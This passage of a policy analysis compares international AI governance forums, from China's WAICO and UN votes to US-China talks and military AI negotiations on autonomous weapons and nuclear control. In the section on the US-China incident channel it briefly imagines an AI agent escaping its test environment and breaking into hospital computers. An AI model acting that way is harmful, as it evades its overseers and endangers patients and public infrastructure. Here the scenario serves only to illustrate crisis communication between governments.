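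Voluntary texts are also easier to update. OECD governments have revised the Recommendation twice since 2019 without asking their parliaments to ratify the changes. An amendment to the Council of Europe's convention would take effect only after every party had accepted it. This rule protects governments from duties they never agreed to, but one slow parliament could delay a change for years, and AI has changed a great deal since diplomats finished the convention in 2024.

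The lack of binding rules would not be a weakness if WAICO only meant to train officials and share technology. But *Guangming Daily* presents it as an answer to rules that lag behind the technology and to governance split among too many forums. Training will not solve either problem unless members also agree on common rules, and the assurance about unnecessary constraints suggests that many of them joined because they did not expect any.

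### Is a treaty-based body stronger than a club?

A treaty helps a body to last. GPAI had no treaty and merged its work with the OECD's after four years. The G7, which also has no treaty, has lasted much longer, but it had to ask the OECD to run its reporting framework. In both cases the OECD could take on the work because it had staff and regular income. It has both because its members fund it every year under its 1960 founding convention.

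The contrast between a Chinese treaty and Western voluntary texts is therefore partly misleading. The OECD is itself a treaty-based organisation, although its recommendations on AI are voluntary. Its record supports China's view that AI governance needs a permanent institution, but the OECD took decades to build the expertise that makes its reports useful.

A treaty helps much less in getting rules applied. The G7 published its code in October 2023 and had the first company reports about eighteen months later. The Council of Europe opened its convention for signature in September 2024, and more than two years later it has still not entered into force. So far it has produced less than even the G7's thin reports. This comparison somewhat favours the G7, because an unchecked report is a smaller achievement than a legal right to contest a decision. If the convention enters into force, it will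 give people that right, which they could never get from the code.

The Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 founded in 1989 to fight money laundering, shows that an institution can be strong without a treaty. Its recommendations are not legally binding, but they are detailed, its members inspect one another's laws and practice, and it publishes lists of countries that do not meet its standards. Banks treat those countries with caution, so governments often change their laws to get off the list. No AI forum combines detailed rules, inspections and consequences for falling short. The Hiroshima framework has a detailed questionnaire but no inspections, and companies face no comparable consequence for leaving it blank.

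Governments can also leave a treaty. Any party to the Council of Europe's convention may withdraw on its own decision, without giving a reason, after about three months' notice. Withdrawal is slower and more visible than staying away from a summit.

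## American withdrawal and China's claim to defend multilateralism

Since Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, the United States has announced its exit from dozens of international organisations and refused to support AI texts that most of its allies accepted. Chinese officials use the contrast to present China as the defender of multilateralism, by which they mean governments making decisions together as equals. But on AI, the United States has withdrawn much less than its officials' speeches suggest, which weakens some observers' conclusion that China is filling a vacuum.

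### Refusals in Paris and New York

Vice President JD Vance explained the new policy to the Paris summit on 11 February 2025. He warned that heavy regulation could kill a young industry, criticised the EU's rules on online platforms and personal data, and advised other governments against buying cheap technology from authoritarian states. According to Brookings, he also complained about "hand-wringing about safety". He still asked for international regimes that would help AI develop instead of strangling it. The United States then declined to sign the summit's statement, without giving detailed public reasons.

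Britain also declined to sign, for almost the opposite reason. A government spokesperson said the statement gave too little practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address harder questions about national security. Britain signed other documents at the summit, on cybersecurity and AI's environmental effects, and denied that it was following Washington. Some doubted this, because the British government was trying hard to stay on good terms with Trump. But a text that met Britain's stated objections would have been even less acceptable to Vance.

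America's AI Action Plan, which the White House published on 23 July 2025, complained that too many efforts in bodies such as the UN, the OECD, the G7 and the G20 promoted burdensome regulation or vague codes of conduct, or had come under the influence of Chinese companies. The complaint about codes presumably covered the G7's code for developers, which American diplomats had helped to write less than two years earlier. The plan told the State and Commerce Departments to use America's position in these bodies to argue for lighter rules and against Chinese influence, and did not recommend leaving any of them.

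On the same day, Trump ordered officials to promote exports of complete packages of American AI. The Action Plan argued that countries unable to buy from the United States would turn to its rivals. The order led to the export programme that Kratsios promoted in New Delhi, where Perrigo heard him call America "the only AI superpower willing and able" to give its partners real independence. The administration therefore had an international policy on AI, which was to make other countries depend on American products, and it saw little need for shared rules.

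American opposition at the UN hardened over six months. In August 2025 the General Assembly created its scientific panel and its yearly dialogue on AI without a vote. The American delegation could have forced one, as it did at the same meeting on a routine text about cooperation with a group of former Soviet republics. It lost that vote 114 to 1, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

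In February 2026 the United States asked for a vote on the appointment of the panel's forty experts. Its representative called the panel and the dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The Assembly appointed the experts by 117 votes to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States in voting against. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Ukraine said it supported the panel but objected to a Russian expert with links to a state-owned bank. America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did China and Russia, according to WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026).

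The American representative based her objection on sovereignty, which China also cites in its declarations. Washington was resisting UN influence over a technology in which American companies lead, while China uses the term mostly against foreign interference and export bans.

### What the United States left and what it kept

In January 2026 Trump ordered the government to withdraw from 66 international organisations, 31 of them UN bodies. Most had little to do with AI, and they included bodies working on climate science, cotton and tropical timber. The most relevant to AI was probably the Freedom Online Coalition, on whose behalf the Swiss minister Albert Rösti spoke at the UN dialogue in July. At the end of December 2026 the United States is also due to leave UNESCO, which produced the UN system's recommendation on AI ethics.

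American officials kept working in the OECD, the G7, the G20 and the network of testing institutes, none of which were on the list. The United States also still wants posts at the UN. At the same meeting where it lost the vote on the AI panel, the Assembly appointed an American, Paul Hanna, to a five-year term in the unit that inspects UN agencies.

A week after that vote, the United States endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, as did every other G7 country and China. The declaration is voluntary, so endorsing it was a way to show willingness without taking on obligations. But Washington had refused to endorse the Paris statement, which was not binding either. Kratsios said in New Delhi that the United States would "totally reject" global governance of AI, but Brookings notes that in the same speech he called both regulatory and non-regulatory frameworks, apparently national ones, a "necessity".

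The best evidence that the United States has not simply withdrawn comes from the G20, which it chairs in 2026. Howard Lutnick's Commerce Department and Michael Kratsios's White House Office of Science and Technology Policy invited ministers to Chapel Hill, North Carolina, in September to discuss new technologies. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia attended, and Elon Musk took part by video, which Stan called an unusual guest list for a meeting of governments. The ministers agreed on a six-part statement, with topics ranging from training to supply chains, and a separate text called the Carolina Principles, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026).

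In *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026), G20 ministers say that policy should "intentionally promote innovation". They would apply each sector's existing rules where appropriate and limit new regulation to problems that those rules can't address. A hospital's AI system for reading scans, for example, would come under the rules for medical devices, and a government would write a new rule only if the system raised a problem they didn't cover. Kratsios had asked for almost exactly this in prepared remarks that Reuters saw and GDN Online published on the second day of the meeting. His main demand therefore survived the negotiations, unless diplomats had already settled the wording before he spoke.

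The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026) reports that all G20 members endorsed the principles, which advise against creating new regulatory bodies for AI. Those members include the EU, which has the strictest AI law in the world, and China, which had just founded WAICO. Neither had to give up much, because the EU can argue that general-purpose models are the kind of novelty the text allows for, and WAICO isn't a regulator. In their statement, the G20 ministers also reserved the right to build their "own sovereign policy frameworks". Nine days later, the Chinese state portal China.com.cn published a commentary whose title, *“卡罗来纳原则”藏着美国利己盘算* (2026), accuses the United States of hiding selfish calculations in the principles.

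The principles are as vague as the declarations Washington dislikes, but they show that the United States can still bring governments together on AI and get them to start from its draft, even while its own officials disagree. On the second day of the meeting, *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop* (Curi, 2026) described an administration that wanted the world to follow its lead but was divided over which direction to take.

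### The talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States also opened direct talks on AI with China in 2026, the first since the Biden administration held a single round in Geneva in May 2024.

Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026. Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said afterwards that they had agreed to hold a dialogue between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was more specific and spoke of a "protocol" to keep AI models away from non-state actors, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump Wraps China Visit*. Such a protocol would be hard to reconcile with China's support for open-weight models, which anyone can download, including terrorist groups. Specialists whom DigiChina asked about the visit were unsure how much the new channels would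 achieve.

Chinese and American officials held the first round of their AI dialogue in September, shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington. A Chinese commerce ministry spokesperson said in the Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) that it was part of the eighth round of their trade negotiations. The Americans proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security, according to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026).

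The leaders then approved a regular dialogue on risks and benefits, and a channel for reporting incidents. Each government published its own summary of the agreement. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both, and they match almost word for word, with two differences. The American summary uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, where the Chinese one uses "AI", and it says the next exchange would take place "by November 2026" rather than "in November". The White House had announced in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) that both sides would use the new term, but the Chinese government didn't use it even in its summary of the agreement.

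A working channel could be valuable. If an AI agent from an American company escaped its test environment and started breaking into Chinese hospital computers, Chinese officials might take this for an attack by the American state. An early call from Washington could prevent retaliation. But *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) points out that it isn't clear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. A government that has lost control of a model may also be reluctant to admit it to its main rival.

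| Meeting in 2026 | What the United States and China accepted on AI | What they left open |
|---|---|---|
| Trump and Xi, Beijing, May | Talks between the two governments | Dates and subjects |
| Trump and Xi, Washington, September | A regular dialogue and an incident channel | What counts as an incident |
| APEC leaders, Shenzhen, November | A non-binding statement on technology, jobs and growth | Any duty to act on it |
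| Trump and Xi, Shenzhen, November | Unclear | Whether they took the September agreement further |
| G20 leaders, Miami, December | Meeting opens on 14 December | Whether leaders adopt the Carolina Principles |

On 11 November, Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported on a speech in which Bessent still described the two countries as setting up the channel. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen eight days later. It is unclear whether officials held the exchange due in November.

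Linking the dialogue to the trade talks put AI on an agenda that both presidents cared about, but it also means that a quarrel over tariffs or chips could now interrupt the talks on AI. China did something similar in July 2024, when it suspended talks on nuclear arms control over American weapons sales to Taiwan.

Asia Times reports that Chinese state media and commentators say Washington asked for the talks because it feared losing the AI race, particularly after China recruited partners in Shanghai. Trump and Xi had agreed to the dialogue in May, two months before anyone signed the WAICO agreement, so the dates don't support the part about Shanghai. Worry about Chinese models in general may well have contributed.

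Kratsios wrote on X that the dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". So the administration would discuss the most dangerous systems with China, the other country that builds them, but not in a forum where a hundred other countries had a vote. China accepted this arrangement without public objection.

### How China made its case

Li Qiang proposed a world AI organisation at the Shanghai conference on 26 July 2025, three days after the White House published its AI plan. Both dates followed schedules fixed long before, although the proposal looked like a rapid answer. A presidential order in January had given American officials 180 days to write their plan, and the Shanghai conference takes place every July. Ministers or officials of similar rank from more than thirty countries took part in 2025, according to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial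 Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026), and arranging their attendance would have taken more than three days. The coincidence still helped Li, because journalists could contrast an American plan about winning a race with a Chinese proposal for cooperation.

On 1 November 2025 Xi took the proposal to the APEC leaders' meeting in Gyeongju, South Korea. According to Fudan University's account, this was the first time China's top leader had formally raised it at a multilateral summit. Xi wanted the proposed organisation to provide "public goods" that every country could use, through cooperation on development strategies, rules and technical standards. Trump had flown home after meeting Xi in Busan two days earlier, leaving Bessent to represent the United States.

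China made the proposal part of a broader argument about global governance on 17 June 2026, when the State Council's information office presented a white paper, *More Just and Equitable Global Governance: China's Principles, Proposals and Actions*. The title echoes the Global Governance Initiative, which Xi announced in September 2025. The initiative begins with the sovereign equality of states and also calls for multilateralism and respect for international law. Xinhua reported at the time that China was stepping up preparations for WAICO. The AI organisation became one example of how China would reform international institutions, and a government could welcome it for that reason without having thought much about AI.

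A month later, Xi opened the Shanghai conference with an appeal to "true multilateralism". Michael Caster, writing for CEIAS, describes this appeal as usual for the party and says China increasingly uses the phrase to justify parallel institutions that it leads. Veronika Blablová quotes another line from the launch, that AI should be a "symphony of international cooperation" and no country's solo performance.

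China's record of defending multilateralism varies by forum. It has consistently supported the UN's two AI bodies. It backed their creation and voted to appoint the experts, while the United States opposed them. After the February vote, China's representative asked the panel to treat capacity building as a "core issue", a fair request given China's interest in the subject. WAICO is a weaker example of multilateralism because China designed it alone and put it outside the UN, and China's talks with the United States are bilateral.

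### Have the Americans left a vacuum?

The argument that China fills a vacuum combines the claims that the United States has left, that other governments want a new leader, and that they accept China in that role.

The United States remains in the main forums on AI, but it has stopped supporting common rules and the UN bodies that might one day propose them. This change matters, but as a member the United States can still obstruct agreements and influence the agenda. The New Delhi declaration stayed voluntary because the Americans took part, and G20 members spent September discussing light regulation because the United States held the chair. The United States also had less leadership to give up than the argument about withdrawal implies, since other governments had convened the Western-led forums even when Washington was friendly to them.

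The argument is strongest on development aid. In July 2025 the United States closed its aid agency, USAID, which had paid for digital training and infrastructure in many poor countries. The new Tech Corps and export finance help governments buy American products, but they may offer little to a ministry with no money to buy anything. China's offer of free training and models is more attractive. American cuts may have made it easier for China to recruit these governments, but China was already courting them before Trump returned. Its Global AI Governance Initiative and its UN resolution on capacity building both date from the Biden years.

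Other governments' statements after the vote on the UN panel suggest that most want a working institution and don't much mind who started it. Spain's representative, speaking also for Costa Rica, said AI needed frameworks "that no State can build by itself". Britain asked the experts to publish their procedures for writing reports and settling disagreements. The EU, joined by Australia, Canada, South Korea and Switzerland, stressed the panel's independence. Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, wanted developing countries to have a fair part in shaping the rules and, like the others, did not ask another power to take America's place.

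Perrigo reported that many delegates in New Delhi also discussed the fears of "middle powers" such as Europe, Canada and India about depending on a single power. Trump's threat to seize Greenland and his doubts about NATO had made American allies rethink their reliance on American technology, and middle powers increasingly saw a need to train their own models or design their own chips. Governments that have just recognised this risk are unlikely to rush into depending on another power.

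European governments have meanwhile kept the Western-led forums going. The EU has ratified the Council of Europe's convention, Britain coordinates the testing network and Switzerland is preparing the next summit. Japan's main contribution, the Hiroshima Process Friends Group, predates Trump's second term, but it gives Japan a way to keep dozens of governments supporting the G7's texts whatever the US position.

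The United States still belongs to the G7, the OECD and the testing network, and it pays more of the OECD's budget than any other member. European and Japanese officials have taken over calling the meetings and writing the drafts, but they can't replace American cooperation in testing, because most of the strongest models belong to American companies. If Washington told those companies to stop sharing unreleased models with foreign institutes, Britain could still chair the network, but its members would have much less to test.

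Some governments say they accept China as a leader. According to Xinhua, Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, told the Shanghai conference that he appreciated "China's leadership" in setting up WAICO and thought the organisation could become a leading institution for the future of AI. Blablová thinks China may look the more stable and predictable partner after Washington's abrupt changes on access to advanced models. This is a serious argument for a government planning its hospitals or schools around a foreign system.

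China's claim has won more limited acceptance. In February, 117 governments voted for a UN panel that the United States opposed, and by November, 38 had joined the organisation that China founded. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because a treaty, unlike a vote, needs ratifying. But if most governments that broke with Washington over the panel had wanted another country to follow, more of them would probably have signed in Shanghai, where no EU or G7 government did. Caster wants Europe to treat Serbia's signature as a "wake-up call", which is a reasonable warning that other European states might follow.

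Signing up to WAICO may be weak evidence that a government accepts China's leadership. Georgia joined the EU's statement in February welcoming the UN panel and defending its independence, then signed up to WAICO in July. It evidently saw no contradiction, and there may not be one. Governments like Georgia's accept China as a host, a source of training or a supplier of models. Following China's lead would mean adopting a rule they dislike because China asked them to, and no WAICO member has yet faced that choice.

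China's own conduct also weakens its claim to defend multilateralism. WAICO promises every country a part in governing AI, but the agreement on what to do when an advanced model causes a serious incident is between the United States and China. That dialogue excludes Kazakhstan and Brazil as well as Britain and Japan.

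## Forums on military AI

Governments mostly discuss military AI in separate forums, where the Chinese-led and Western-led camps are much harder to distinguish. In February 2026, the United States and China both declined to endorse a declaration on AI in warfare that Britain, France, Kenya and Pakistan supported. The two countries have also acted alike on the incident channel.

### Why most civilian forums leave out military AI

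The UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue are limited to non-military AI. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) describes a clear separation within the UN between military and non-military AI. The EU's AI Act does not apply to systems that serve only military purposes, and the Council of Europe's convention leaves out national defence. At the Paris summit in 2025, governments that wanted to address weapons did so in a separate declaration on human control.

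Governing civilian and military AI in separate forums makes agreement easier, because health and trade ministries can discuss medical AI without involving generals who want to keep their capabilities secret. But the separation is hard to maintain, since a model that finds faults in a hospital's software can also find them in an enemy's radar network.

China has no summit series or organisation of its own for military AI. Western governments or their close partners started two of the three main venues where governments have worked on the issue.

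| | REAIM summits | Political Declaration | Geneva talks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Started by | The Netherlands and South Korea, 2023 | United States, 2023 | Parties to a 1981 weapons convention; expert group since 2017 |
| Subject | All military AI | All military AI and autonomy | Lethal autonomous weapons |
| Text | Three summit documents | One list of good practices | A draft that the chair keeps revising |
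| Support | The Hague: about 60 countries; Seoul: 61; A Coruña: 45 | More than 50 countries | About 100 countries want binding rules |
| Legal form | Not binding | Not binding | Undecided |

### The REAIM summits

The first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), held in The Hague on 15 and 16 February 2023, drew about 2,000 delegates from governments, companies, universities and civil society, according to the Government of the Netherlands (2023). Just Security's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit* counts 57 states that agreed on the summit's Call to Action, including every permanent member of the UN Security Council except Russia. Other reports put the number above 60. Critics complained that the modest text did not address AI-guided drones, according to the South China Morning Post's *US, China, other nations urge 'responsible' use of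 military artificial intelligence*.

The second summit, in Seoul in September 2024, produced a twenty-point Blueprint for Action. According to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit on Use of AI*, 61 of the 96 countries present endorsed it. The endorsers included the United States but not China. The most contentious point was a promise to keep humans in control of actions concerning the use of nuclear weapons.

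Spain hosted the third summit in A Coruña on 4 and 5 February 2026. On the final day, 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed its Pathways to Action, as Waldersee (2026) reported in *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*. Others joined later, and *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists 45 countries. That is fewer than in Seoul, but the drop is smaller than the first reports suggested.

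In A Coruña, governments went into more detail about what armed forces should do. The resulting document (REAIM, 2026) invites them to review the legality of new AI weapons, test systems for defined uses, keep audit trails and consider ways to communicate in a crisis. AI that advises commanders should "support, not replace" human judgement, and the right degree of human involvement depends partly on operators' training and fatigue. For example, an exhausted officer who approves forty targets in an hour may not have real control over the decisions.

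The extra detail may have reduced support. Yasmin Afina, a researcher at the UN's disarmament research institute who advised on the process, told Waldersee that some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies, even though the text was not binding. Several delegates said that tension between the United States and its European allies also made some countries hesitant to sign joint agreements.

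### Ten years of talks in Geneva

The Geneva talks are narrower, covering only autonomous weapons, which, once activated, can identify, select and attack a target without further human intervention. Governments hold the talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. They decide by consensus, so a single government can block any result.

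After more than ten years of talks on autonomous weapons, governments agree that the laws of war apply to these weapons and that humans remain responsible for using them. Support has also grown for a two-tier system that would ban those that can't comply with the laws of war and restrict the rest, but governments disagree about which weapons belong in each tier.

Much of the argument is about definitions. According to Bruun and colleagues, China, Israel, Russia and the United States insisted in 2025 on limiting the talks to "lethal" weapons. Most governments wanted to drop the word, because a weapon that only injures people or destroys equipment might otherwise escape the rules. India, Japan and Singapore wanted to cover only weapons that identify, select and attack targets by themselves. Britain, Switzerland and others thought that selecting a target already includes identifying it, and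 feared that adding "identify" would make the scope too narrow.

Human control is the other main dispute. The chair, the Dutch diplomat Robert in den Bosch, proposed the phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgment", which most governments liked. Austria and Pakistan argued that the laws of war already require such control implicitly. American officials called it useful guidance but not an existing legal duty. On the Austrian view, an army that sent out drones that chose their own targets could break the law by giving up control, even if the drones hit only enemy soldiers, whereas on the American view a court would have to find another violation.

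In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 countries, including France, Germany, Kazakhstan and Pakistan, that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the chair's draft. According to a United Nations transcript, In den Bosch told a preparatory meeting that the expert group had adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. That March he had said that governments would realistically miss António Guterres's 2026 deadline for a binding agreement, ThePrint reported.

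At a review conference that ended early on 21 November, governments gave themselves two years to propose rules, which could be legally binding or optional, according to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026). The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026) reports that about 100 countries had wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. A diplomat from a country that favours new laws called the outcome "disappointing but could have been much worse".

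Supporters of a treaty therefore got a deadline but no decision on the more important question of legal form. Since the next stage also depends on consensus, opponents can raise their objections again in two years.

### China's position from 2021 to 2026

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs set out the country's general position in its *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (December 2021). China wanted humans to keep control of weapons, be able to suspend them at any time, and bear final responsibility. It also asked major powers not to seek "absolute military advantage" and opposed "drawing ideological lines", a phrase it used again in its civilian Initiative two years later.

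The position became more precise in China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022), which divides autonomous weapons into acceptable and unacceptable ones. China suggested that governments could negotiate a legal ban on weapons with all five of these traits:

- They carry enough explosive or other means to kill.
- They operate without human intervention or control during the entire task.
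- Nobody can stop them once they have started.
- They kill and maim regardless of conditions and targets.
- They learn from their surroundings and develop beyond what people expected.

The ban would cover almost nothing that an army would want to buy, because commanders have little use for a weapon they can't stop and the laws of war already forbid indiscriminate attacks. A drone that hunts soldiers without anyone approving each attack would escape the ban if its operator could call it back. A weapon that nobody could recall but that didn't learn would have only four of the traits. The paper would not class it as acceptable, because humans must be able to suspend acceptable weapons, but the ban would not clearly cover it either.

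Canada asked whether the emphasis on lethality would leave room for non-lethal weapons, according to Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks. China said it wanted a narrow ban because general prohibitions could weaken countries' legitimate defence and their peaceful use of the technology. A narrow ban would also let China support a treaty in public while placing few limits on its own armed forces.

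China endorsed the Call to Action in The Hague, though it recommended working through the UN. It then refused to endorse the Blueprint in Seoul. Asked about the refusal, foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning did not explain it but referred to China's Global AI Governance Initiative (Fox News, 2024). Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)* gives the clause on nuclear weapons as the main reason.

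That can't be the whole explanation for China's conduct, because the A Coruña text had no such clause and China refused it too. At the summit, Li Chijiang, a senior arms-control official, said that weapons must always stay under human control and promised that China would avoid an AI arms race and keep its policy transparent. Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* translates his remarks. Much of this matches what the other governments endorsed, so China was refusing something other than the general principles.

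The same page summarises an explanation by Jin Liang, a reporter for the state-run newspaper *Beijing Daily*. He argues that China found terms such as "responsible use" vague, feared that the rules would preserve the Western lead, and wanted room to develop its own military AI. His explanation is not an official statement, and the complaint about vagueness is unconvincing because China had endorsed a vaguer text in The Hague. The wish for room to develop military AI is more plausible, since China has been catching up in that field.

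China has been friendlier to the UN. In April 2025 its Ministry of Foreign Affairs submitted *Opportunities and Challenges Posed to International Peace and Security* (2025) in response to the Secretary-General's request for views on military AI. Only 31 governments responded, compared with 73 on autonomous weapons a year earlier. The Chinese paper says military AI should "respect and protect human dignity and human rights". Chinese officials evidently have no fixed rule against the term "human rights", although they left it out of their main declarations on civilian AI.

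China conditionally supports a treaty on lethal autonomous weapons. In its Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Statement by Chinese Delegation at the Thematic Debate on Conventional Weapons* (2025), China supported negotiating binding rules "when the conditions are mature", after governments had agreed on what the rules should cover. A month later, in its *Working paper* (2025), it again called the convention in Geneva the most appropriate forum. China can block any decision there, so the November 2026 outcome was at least tolerable to it. That outcome also suits China's position well, because it allows for a binding text without promising one.

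### The American position from 2023 to 2026

The United States was once the most active government in this field. At the summit in The Hague, it endorsed the Call to Action and launched its own Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. In the final version of November 2023, governments promised to review the legality of weapons, have senior officials oversee the riskiest uses, train operators, test systems thoroughly and be able to switch them off if they behaved unexpectedly.

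More than fifty governments endorsed the Political Declaration, most of them American allies and partners, but China and Russia did not. Its backers met in 2024 and formed working groups to put the promises into practice, but the process stopped when Trump returned to office, according to Just Security. The endorsers had no legal duty to continue, and there was no permanent staff to run the process without the United States.

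The United States also reversed its position in UN votes. In 2024 it supported a resolution on military AI from the Netherlands and South Korea, as well as an Austrian one on autonomous weapons. In 2025 it voted against new texts from the same sponsors. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, described the United States and Russia as notable opponents of the military AI text, which passed with an overwhelming majority.

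In its *Explanation of vote*, the United States delegation promised to reject "any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI". The military AI resolution only convened three days of informal exchanges, so the delegation was objecting to where such talks might lead. It added that it would welcome engagement outside the UN with other countries.

But REAIM is outside the UN, and the United States still declined to endorse the A Coruña text three months later. A more likely reason is a general dislike of new restrictions on its armed forces. Just Security points to the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026, which replaces "utopian idealism" with "hard-nosed realism" and allows "any lawful use" of AI. Trump's officials could have argued that American practice already met most of the Pathways to Action, since they called the United States the "gold standard" for military AI when explaining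 the UN vote. They evidently saw no benefit in joining others in endorsing a list of good practices.

### Human control over nuclear weapons

Two months after China refused the Blueprint in Seoul, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Each government included this in its own summary of the meeting. It was the first such commitment the two countries' leaders had made together.

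China had therefore agreed with Biden on a principle close to the one it had just refused in Seoul. The wording may explain part of the difference. GZERO Media (2024) quotes the Seoul promise as covering "all actions" concerning the use of nuclear weapons, and the full clause included actions critical to informing a decision to use them. An AI system that analyses radar data and warns a president of incoming missiles would probably fall under the Seoul clause, but it could comply with the Lima statement as long as the president decides whether to fire back.

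The setting also mattered, because in Lima China was making a promise with the country whose military AI it most needs to worry about, while in Seoul it would have been signing a text that others had drafted. But the Lima statement contained no definitions and provided for no inspections or follow-up talks. Biden had only two months left in office when he made it, and it does not bind Trump.

Others have since tried to turn the idea into a general rule. In June 2025, Guterres urged all nuclear-armed states to agree that humans would make any decision to use nuclear weapons. That September, a commission set up by the REAIM process recommended a legally binding agreement, according to RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026). The governments in A Coruña did not take up this recommendation, even though their text was not binding.

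Mexico brought the question to the General Assembly, which adopted a resolution on 1 December 2025 demanding human control over nuclear command systems. The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. The United States, Russia, Britain and France voted against. RSIS notes that every nuclear-armed state either opposed the text or abstained, so China abstained.

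These votes don't show that Washington or Beijing has abandoned the Lima commitment. The United States, Britain and France promised human control in a joint paper for a 2022 nuclear conference but still opposed the resolution. They may have objected to the Assembly making demands about their arsenals, or to the resolution's reference to the "total elimination" of nuclear weapons.

UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute, mentions an unofficial dialogue on AI and international security between Tsinghua University and the Brookings Institution. Such talks can't commit the Chinese or US government, but they let former officials and researchers work out what terms like "human control" would mean in practice before diplomats negotiate over them.

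### Who votes with whom

The table compares what the two governments did on the main texts.

| Date | Text | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | REAIM, The Hague | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| November 2023 | Political Declaration | Author | Did not endorse |
| September 2024 | REAIM, Seoul | Endorsed | Declined |
| November 2024 | Lima statement on nuclear weapons | Agreed | Agreed |
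| December 2025 | UN resolution on military AI | Against | Almost certainly in favour |
| December 2025 | UN resolution on autonomous weapons | Against | Abstained |
| December 2025 | UN resolution on nuclear command systems | Against | Abstained |
| February 2026 | REAIM, A Coruña | Declined | Declined |

Countries did not split into two blocs in the December 2025 UN votes on military AI. American allies did not mostly vote with the United States, nor did WAICO's members mostly vote with China. The same five countries voted against all three resolutions: Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States. Britain and France joined them only on the resolution about nuclear weapons, and China opposed none.

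WAICO's founders also disagree about military AI. Brazil and Kazakhstan co-sponsored the resolution on autonomous weapons with Austria and Belgium, while Russia voted against it. At least four founders, Georgia, Kenya, Pakistan and Senegal, endorsed the A Coruña text, which China refused to endorse. These governments all took their positions before joining WAICO, but their signatures in July suggest that China did not make agreement on military AI a condition of membership.

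Governments are divided on military AI mainly between those that want new limits and those that want to keep their freedom of action. Several of the strongest military powers are in the second group, but they don't form a bloc. Britain and France endorsed all three REAIM texts although both have nuclear weapons. China is at least open to a treaty that the United States opposes, but the ban China proposes is so narrow that the practical difference between the two countries' positions may be small.

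The joint refusal by Washington and Beijing in A Coruña is also not evidence of cooperation. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, told Waldersee that governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma" because they wanted responsible limits but feared being held back while their adversaries were not. On this account, Washington and Beijing refused the same text because each distrusts the other. A count of endorsements would miss this rivalry, since it can lead both governments to the same decision.

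The United States, China and Russia had already stayed out of the 1997 treaty against landmines and the 2008 treaty against cluster munitions. Their conduct on autonomous weapons follows the same pattern, so it is weak evidence of how they will behave on civilian AI, where the United States and China want other countries to use their products and have more reason to recruit partners.

If the Geneva talks fail, supporters of a ban on some autonomous weapons could use the same route, negotiating either in the General Assembly, where no government has a veto, or outside the UN. American and Russian objections could not block a treaty in either case, but it would probably not bind the countries with the most advanced weapons.

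## What rival forums on the internet and cyberspace led to

Disputes over internet governance are the closest precedent for the two tracks on AI. For more than two decades, governments have argued over who should make rules for the internet and for conduct in cyberspace. The strongest countries have refused to accept some rules, and dissatisfied governments have repeatedly set up their own forums or written their own texts. China and Russia have usually been on one side, and the United States, Europe and Japan on the other.

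### Cyber sovereignty and its opponents

Cyber sovereignty is the principle that each state has authority over the internet within its borders, including the cables, the data and what people may read, and that other states should not interfere. In China's version, governments should also write the international rules together as equals.

The principle starts from the almost undisputed idea that a country's laws apply online. For example, a Kenyan court can order a Kenyan website to take down a fraudulent advertisement. Supporters also had a fair complaint about American influence, because until 2016 ICANN, the non-profit organisation that coordinates domain names such as .com and .ke, did part of its work under a contract with the US government.

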